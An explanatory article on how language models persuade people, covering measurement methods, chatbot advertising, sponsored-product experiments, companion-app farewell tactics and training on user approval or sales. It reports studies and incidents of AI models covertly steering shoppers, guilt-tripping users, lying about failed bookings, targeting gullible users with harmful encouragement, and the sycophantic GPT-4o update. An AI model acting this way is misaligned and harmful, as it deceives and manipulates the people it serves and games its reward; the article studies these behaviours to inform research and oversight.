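# Persuasion by language models: commercial pressure, defences and political influence

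## What persuasion by a language model is and how it is measured

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can change what people believe and do by talking with them, and political scientists, psychologists and AI companies now study how strongly and by what means. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that, in typed conversations about British policy, models moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that a chatbot barely shifted its users' views after working arguments into their everyday conversations for eight weeks. To make sense of both results, readers need some terms and an explanation of how researchers measure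 persuasion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means using communication to change what someone believes, prefers or does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat it as a form of influence that a person can at least in theory resist, unlike coercion, which works through threats or other incentives too strong to refuse. They divide persuasion by how the change comes about. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief.

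A fitness chatbot can urge a user to exercise more by describing trial findings on exercise and heart disease that the user can look up, by shaming the user about their body, or by making up a statistic. The conclusion is the same in each case, and it may well be true and good for the user, so the conclusion alone cannot show whether the chatbot manipulated the user.

Persuasion can cause harm without being manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system whose good arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to develop an eating disorder, which they class as an outcome harm. Manipulation also does a process harm, because it overrides the person's judgement even if nothing bad follows. A developer can check a model's replies for manipulative tactics before release, but outcomes are harder to foresee because the same advice can affect users differently. For example, advice to count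 calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a human fitness coach who cites the health evidence and shames the client in the same session. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the field, discusses facts selected to favour one side. The listener can check each fact but still ends up with a lopsided picture. El-Sayed and colleagues also consider arguments in technical language that the audience cannot follow to be manipulation presented as rational persuasion. A chatbot that produces thirty accurate claims in ten minutes falls somewhere in between, since a reader could check any one of them but has time to check almost none.

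*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion more broadly, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends the change. In its main example, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, a belief Google had not intended to create.

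Jones and Bergen point out that a definition of deception without intent groups random errors with falsehoods that serve a goal, which are probably more dangerous in the hands of someone malicious. They suggest looking at behaviour instead of mental states. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can give a true answer but gives a false one when its instructions or rewards favour that. An experimenter can test for this by changing the instructions, without first settling whether a program has intentions.

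### Training and instructions

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training on hundreds of billions of words or more sets these numbers and produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Its training text includes advertisements, speeches and online arguments, so it also learns some skill at persuasive writing.

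Post-training is the further training that makes a base model behave in a wanted way, for instance as a helpful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate sample conversations. They can also train a separate reward model to score replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model for persuasion. They trained it on 56,283 conversations from experiments that had recorded people's opinions before and after, so that it could predict, at any point in a conversation, how much the other person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

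That procedure only picks among the persuading model's drafts, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes replies, each reply receives a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model or from a more direct measure, such as whether the customer bought the product. The model gets better at whatever earns a high score, whether that is accuracy, pleasing the user or shifting opinions. Jones and Bergen worry that a model trained this way could discover methods of persuasion that its developers do not understand, much as programs trained by reinforcement learning play Go better than the people who made them.

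A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator puts ahead of every conversation and that the user usually does not see. Writing one takes far less effort than any training, and the same model can tutor children under one system prompt and sell insurance under another. In their field experiment, Velez and colleagues used a system prompt, with no retraining, to make an ordinary assistant argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

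### The standard experiment

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants have a conversation and state their views before and after it. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 British adults, followed the usual steps. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They passed a short writing test and read in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model. The software randomly assigned each of them a political issue. They rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

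Participants were then randomly assigned to a persuasive model or the control group. The model and style of argument were also random. The chats lasted two to ten turns. Participants could stop after two and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. They then rated the same statements again and learned what the study had been about.

The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

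persuasive effect = average opinion afterwards in the persuasion group − average opinion afterwards in the control group

A person's ratings can change between the first and second survey even if nothing has persuaded them, because people rarely answer the same question identically twice and some guess what the researchers hope to see. Subtracting the control group's change from the persuasion group's removes the drift from inconsistent answers, which affects both groups. It removes the effect of guessing the study's purpose less well, because only the persuasion group has heard an argument to agree with.

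The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group does. In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with a model about a neutral subject, which also cancels out any effect of chatting itself. Velez and colleagues had the control group discuss their impressions of autumn. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used an unrelated video or a blank page. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), set a harder comparison by having its control group read cards that favoured one side. Its results therefore measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and the total effect could be large even if that addition is small.

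Dropouts can also make people seem easier to persuade than they are, if those who find the chatbot irritating quit. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being randomly assigned to a group. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their results assuming that none of these people had changed their minds, and the main findings held.

### Reading the numbers

Papers report the persuasive effect in several units, and the same result can look large or small depending on the unit. In an invented experiment, 2,000 people, split evenly between a control group and a persuasion group, rate their support for charging cars to enter a city's centre. Average support in both groups starts at 45 out of 100. Afterwards it is 46 in the control group and 55 in the persuasion group, so the effect is 9 points.

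Researchers usually write an average change of 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 as 9 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or a fifth of people may have moved by 45 and the rest not at all. Readers can easily mistake the figure for 9 people in 100 changing sides.

Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so researchers compare effects by dividing each one by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the 9-point effect is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 standard deviations.

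A campaign would rather know how many votes changed. If everyone with a rating above 50 counts as a supporter and the ratings follow a bell curve, about 44% of the control group support the charge, compared with 58% of the persuasion group, a difference of 14 percentage points. Support rises by more than the 9-point increase in ratings because so many people are near the middle, where a small increase can take them above 50. If half the city had started at 10 and half at 90, the same increase would have moved them to 19 and 99 and produced no new supporters. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead. In this example, the odds of support are 58 to 42 in the persuasion group and 44 to 56 in the control group, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.8.

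The subtraction doesn't use the ratings from before the chat, but adjusting for them makes the result more precise. With a thousand people in each group, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, mostly because people held different opinions to begin with. If opinions before and after the chat correlate at 0.9, the adjustment cuts the margin to about 1 point.

Besides the covert treatment, Velez and colleagues had some participants have one openly persuasive conversation of the kind typically used in survey studies, so the sizes of the two effects can be compared.

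| Treatment | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Yes/no support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |

The last column treats one survey question as a hypothetical ballot, with neutral answers as votes against, so a supporter who became neutral counts as a lost vote. The 1-point figure for covert persuasion is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

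The measured effect also depends on whom the model argues with. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average treatment moved participants as a whole by 9.4 points and those who had disagreed at the start by 15.2, since people who already agree have little room to move. Velez and colleagues always argued against the participant's view (and picked a side at random for the undecided), so their figures are better compared with the 15.2 than with the 9.4.

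### What the design cannot show

A persuasive effect measures how much people changed their minds, regardless of what changed them. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure the process of persuasion separately, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One system prompt told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. Another gave it only the goal and forbade deception. A second language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, then searched the replies about public policy for eight such tactics. It found them in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and 8.8% under the others. The two versions were about equally effective at changing views on policy, though the manipulative instructions persuaded more people on some measures in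 the finance and health studies. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds, and a large persuasive effect does not prove that manipulation occurred.

Researchers pay participants in survey experiments to talk, so the experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often people would choose to have one. If only one user in fifty ever had a conversation like the invented one above, the average effect across all users would be 0.18 points rather than 9. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025, doubting that people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey. Participants may also know that the AI will try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted of Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters, which left it unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.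 The experiments could also underestimate persuasion. Velez and colleagues observe that survey participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, while a real assistant may know its user well and has weeks in which to repeat itself.

People give up nothing when they move a slider to report an opinion, and they may never act on that opinion. Some researchers therefore add a small test of behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus worth about £3 to support a cause that matched their final view, and revealed only afterwards that the organisations were invented. These actions require more commitment than a rating, but they still take place in the same session, and the stakes are far lower than in a vote or a decision about a pension.

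Participants also give the second rating minutes after the conversation, while the arguments are fresh, and only a later survey of the same people can show what lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from their contest with human experts, typically ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9.

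## Why companies profit from persuasive models

Persuasion is easier for a shop than for a political campaign, because a customer can pay within minutes of the conversation, while a voter's change of opinion has to last until election day. Companies can profit from a persuasive model by charging advertisers to promote products, keeping subscribers and users of companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner) from leaving, selling goods, and running personal agents that shop on a user's behalf. Such advertising had grown into a business worth billions of dollars a year by the end of 2026.

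### Advertising beside the answer

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said that ads would be labelled and appear below the answer, that advertisers would not influence the answer or see the conversation, and that OpenAI would not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. More expensive plans would stay free of ads.

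OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the software matches available ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads, so someone asking about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. A language model reads the chat and nominates suitable ads, but the ads do not affect the answer because this system runs separately from the one that writes the reply, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported in October.

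OpenAI aimed for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual rate at $1 billion by the end of August. In October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December that the annual rate had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These rates scale up revenue from a short period to a full year, and a period that includes Cyber Monday is unusually good. If the rate climbed steadily between these dates, actual revenue for 2026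 will be less than $1.5 billion.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so $3 billion a year is $2.50 per user. To reach $100 billion without adding users, OpenAI would need about $83 from each, not far below the $96 price of a year of Go. It could show more ads, charge more for them or make them more persuasive. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of advertising and subscriptions on AI platforms, recommends separating growth into new users, more frequent ads, advertiser demand and revenue per view, because the total doesn't show which of these is responsible. It also proposes testing whether a better service earns more per interaction when the number of ads stays the same.

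Advertisers may also push for stronger ad formats. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some agencies complained in August that ChatGPT ads were not performing.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared other companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that they separated advertising from advice in different ways. Google showed ads above and below its AI summaries of search results, and in some countries within them. Microsoft's Copilot put ads below the answer but introduced them with a message explaining how they related to the conversation. Meta could use people's chats with its AI to choose ads for them on its other platforms. Perplexity sold products but said that advertisers could not pay to appear among them, and Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Qiu and Mei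 found no company that openly auctioned places inside the text of an answer, although researchers had already designed such auctions, including some that worked word by word.

An operator can bring a sponsor into a model's answers with a line in the system prompt, without running an auction. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's system prompt mentioned a sponsorship deal with three airlines. The assistant could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Ten models with publicly available weights recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Two older OpenAI models did so in 53%, but the behaviour nearly disappeared when the user briefly asked for a neutral comparison. When instructed to promote payday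 lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, the ten models brought them up in 96% of replies to users in financial distress, and the OpenAI models did so every time. The trials had no human customers, so they could not show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

### When the shop assistant has a sponsor

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did show such advice to customers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse on average than the rest, and a shopper choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

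The experiment had five groups:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Placement:** a chat assistant showed its suggestions as a row of books to swipe through, with sponsored books first, and described all of them neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the same assistant had instructions to nudge shoppers towards sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** shoppers also received a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books.
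- **Hidden persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to persuade without letting the shopper notice.

The assistant ran on one of five leading models, chosen at random: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Salvi and colleagues calculated detection accuracy as the share of the named books that were sponsored, scoring participants who noticed no bias as zero. Finally, the researchers revealed the sponsorship and let participants choose again between the book and the dollar.

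| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving the shop from a search page to a chat made no clear difference, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two groups could easily be chance. Telling the assistant to persuade added 34.4 points to the placement figure, and the five models did about equally well.

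Placement probably had so little effect because it didn't change the advice. Shoppers saw a handful of books with equally neutral descriptions, and a sponsored book's only advantage was that it came first. The persuading assistant rewrote the comparison. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one and praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to present a sponsored book as a match for the shopper's tastes. With unsponsored books, it was 55 points more likely to attach caveats and 42 points more likely to give a perfunctory description. Outright fabrication was rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

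Making the other books look worse seems to have worked better than praise. Caveats about those books and flat descriptions of them were the two best predictors that a shopper would choose a sponsored book, ahead of personalised recommendations. The models picked their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation, and some shoppers may have been both more likely to prompt these tactics and easier to persuade. But the result fits a difference between assistants and ordinary ads. A publisher can praise its own novel in a banner but cannot rewrite the description of the novel next to it, whereas an assistant writes both descriptions.

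With the label, choices of sponsored books fell by only 5.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, so the true effect could be nothing or a reduction of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not use it to judge the assistant's advice.

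The assistant sold fewer sponsored books when it hid its intent. The gap in personal recommendations between sponsored and unsponsored books halved, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, which probably made the assistant less persuasive. It still beat placement by 13.8 points. Only 14.6% of shoppers in that group reported any bias, compared with 22.3% in the open persuasion group. Among the books that shoppers named when they noticed the open persuasion, 80% were sponsored, so shoppers mostly missed the bias because they never became suspicious.

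Depending on the group, 30.3% to 38.7% of shoppers kept their book when first offered the dollar, with no reliable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant created real conviction, because the shoppers it steered valued their choices as much as the others did. The conviction was not very deep, though. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and after the reveal the share who kept their book fell by a net 5 points, or about one in seven of those who had kept it.

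Choosing a free e-book is also a poor guide to how people spend their own money on a laptop or a loan. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for more about the books, although real shoppers can, and each participant used the assistant only once. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book, and might do better.

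### Keeping people in the conversation

Companion apps need users to come back, whether they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI, and found that the chatbots answered 37% of them with an emotional appeal. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. One app, Flourish, did none of this, so a companion app can evidently operate without such appeals.

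De Freitas and colleagues then tested the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies led to up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as a neutral reply, though from a low base, since most people stop typing once they have said goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Participants also felt manipulated and said they would be more likely to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially after needy or coercive messages. A company that measures success in minutes per session would count the longer session as a success, even if the user deleted the app a week later.

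A flat monthly fee gives the provider of a general assistant less reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra money. The most profitable subscribers renew every month and use the assistant little. But the provider still needs people to renew, and a model that pleases them may keep them subscribed as well as a useful one would.

Ads change this calculation, because each extra conversation is another chance to show one. Anthropic gave this as a reason for refusing even ads that stay outside the answer, arguing that they reward a company for keeping people in the app when the most useful conversation may be a short one. In *Claude is a space to think*, it also predicts that advertising incentives will expand once a company's revenue targets depend on them. OpenAI has loosened its ad rules for ChatGPT. In January it excluded ads near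 conversations about health, but by August it was accepting some health and finance ads, having changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Accepting health advertisers does not necessarily mean placing their ads beside conversations about illness, and OpenAI still promised not to let ads influence answers and not to optimise for time spent.

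### Agents that sell and agents that buy

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a chat with a business's own agent, which a user can start by clicking an ad. The chat is labelled and separate from the original conversation, and the user can ask questions before following a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that only selected advertisers in the United States had access at first.

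The format lets a seller hold a conversation with a customer, which an ordinary ad can't do. Smartly, an advertising technology firm working with OpenAI, says that a similar format on Meta's platforms produces five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. Smartly sells the format, and the figure may partly reflect that people who start a chat with a shop are often close to buying already. Unlike users of the assistant in the book experiment, a Sponsored Agent's customers know which business it represents and have not asked it to compare the whole market.

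A personal agent compares products for the user and sometimes buys them too. By May 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity all offered ways to buy products through their assistants. The advertising firms PHD and WARC estimate that consumer spending with the help of AI agents will be $944 billion in 2026 and rise to $3.35 trillion by 2030, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*. Such totals depend heavily on how much an agent must help with a purchase for it to be counted.

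When an AI agent shops for a user, a seller that wants to influence the purchase has to influence the agent. Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on the page and products that the platform endorsed. Sellers could also gain market share by rewriting their product descriptions. No one persuades the user, who may never see the products the agent rejected. The agent's operator can charge sellers for a place on the shortlist. Anthropic says it wants agents to shop for users, but only when the user starts the process and the agent works for nobody else.

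### Which business models reward persuasion

In the book experiment, persuasion changed which book people chose but did not make them more likely to prefer a book to a dollar. A shop that earned the same margin on every book would therefore have gained nothing by steering its customers. A shop can profit from persuasion if a sponsor rewards it for particular sales or if some products have higher margins than others.

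Even then, the shop may lose customers who notice the persuasion. Suppose a sponsor pays $1 each time a shopper chooses its book. Persuasion then brings in about $34 more per 100 shoppers than placement alone. It also makes roughly 13 more of them suspicious, on top of the 10 or so who, judging from the detection figures, would suspect bias even if the assistant described every book neutrally. Persuasion is therefore profitable as long as each additional suspicious shopper costs the shop less than about $2.70 in later business. A souvenir shop that never expects to see its customers again would profit. An assistant with subscribers at $8 a month would lose money if suspicion made just 3 in 100 of these additional suspicious shoppers cancel a year early. More frequent purchases would bring in more money from the sponsor, but they would also give users more chances to notice.

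How many people would leave is uncertain. OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it published no figures, and it kept those ads out of ChatGPT's answers. Competitors can make leaving easier. Anthropic bought a Super Bowl commercial attacking ads in ChatGPT, as PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reported. Competition over quality also delayed advertising. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed ads so that staff could work on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*.

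Legal liability raises the cost of deceptive persuasion in particular. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved a plain factual error with a written record. A customer would find it much harder to prove that an assistant had described a rival product with too little enthusiasm.

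Paid plans give companies the strongest commercial reason to make a model useful instead of persuasive, as long as the person paying is also the one talking to the model. Anthropic says it earns its money from subscriptions and contracts with businesses, and that its models have helped many customers in the advertising industry. When a business pays for a model to run its sales chat, it wants the model to be useful for selling to other people.

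## What training for approval, sales or votes does to a model

A business can get a model to sell by instructing it in a system prompt or by rewarding it for sales during training. The results of training are harder to predict, because the developer chooses what to reward but not which tactics the model learns. A sale earns the same reward whether the customer believed a true description or a false one.

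A small sales advantage for false descriptions is enough to make a model produce more of them. Suppose a model writes sales pitches for phone cases, and one pitch in ten contains an invented detail, such as the material. These pitches succeed 25% of the time and the others 20%. The developer doesn't ask for inventions, but discards the pitches that failed and trains the model to imitate the rest. About 12% of the successful pitches contain an invented detail, so the next version of the model invents details at about that rate. Each round multiplies the odds of an invention by 25/20, or 1.25. After ten rounds about half of the pitches contain one, and after twenty rounds about 91% do.

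The same training process would eliminate made-up claims if they reduced sales, for instance because customers looked up the material before buying. The result therefore depends heavily on what the people or programs giving the reward can check. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

### Training on users' approval

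Developers can also train a model to win users' approval. Many chatbots let people react to a reply with a thumbs-up or an emoji, and these reactions cost the developer nothing, unlike judgements from paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot had left on about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

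Han and colleagues used a reward model trained to predict which replies would receive a heart reaction. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3) to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight by 28%. If the rate started at the usual 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10.

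Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without hearts. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model sometimes scored refusals lower. The replies also became more bubbly, and when hearts were given too much weight, the model kept ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model probably learned to associate warm goodbyes with satisfied users.

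A gushing farewell does little harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether the same kind of training could produce something worse. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, which were themselves language models. The simulated users rated the replies, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, and the cycle repeated. There were four settings:

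- **Therapy-style chat:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them.
- **Booking:** the booking software failed, but users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they did it.
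- **Politics:** users liked replies that agreed with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The booking assistant told users that a failed booking had gone through, or tried to discourage them by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The adviser left out the risks of the harmful choice, and far more users made it.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence when talking to the 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. It also identified these users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably have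 seen nothing wrong, and the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the screening model didn't catch.

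Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they wrote to reward bad behaviour, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training to identify users who reward such behaviour, even if there are only a few, as long as their messages give them away. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Because the users were simulated, the results cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

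### The GPT-4o update

Training on feedback went wrong in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential.

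The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's experiment shows how this can happen, since a new reward reduces the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same.

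OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and report that people who tried this version were also more likely to return each day. The user trials were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same approval that the training had increased.

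On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account says only that user ratings "likely" amplified the problem, and gives no figures separating their effect from that of the other changes. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

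The version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman said the last couple of updates had both been sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose the earlier update's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was less likely to validate whatever users said. Two months later the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

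### Training on clicks, sales and votes

A sycophantic model reinforces what its user already thinks. A model that has to win clicks, sales or votes earns its reward by changing what people do. Meta has trained such a model for its advertisers, who can ask it for new versions of the text they have written. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, first collected old ads that had the same image and audience but different text. From these pairs, a reward model learned which wording attracted more clicks. They then trained the writing model, AdLlama, to maximise

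predicted appeal − β × drift from the original model − α × length

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The drift penalty keeps the text close to what the model would have written before. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the training otherwise produced ads that were too long. In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, AdLlama's users had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate sample ads.

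The formula does not reward accuracy. Advertisers could edit or reject any suggestion, but they also profit from clicks. The test mainly measured clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, so it does not show whether the ads became less truthful.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) also measured truthfulness, but with simulated audiences. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitors who each sacrifice something they value to win. El and Zou used two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

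The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. Some came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Every character read two messages about the same product, candidate or story, commented on them and picked one. In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learns to imitate the message that most characters preferred. The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, is

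RFT loss = −average of log P(winning message | source)

where P is the probability the model gives to that message and the source is the description, biography or article. A lower loss therefore means that the model is more likely to write messages like the winners. El and Zou's second method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict what the 20 characters said:

TFB loss = RFT loss − λ × average of the sum of log P(comment | source, both messages)

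They set λ, the weight on the comments, to 1. Votes only show which pitch won, so the comments are meant to help the model learn which part of a pitch worked.

El and Zou then compared the trained models head-to-head with the originals on new products, candidates and stories. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the speeches and posts for disinformation.

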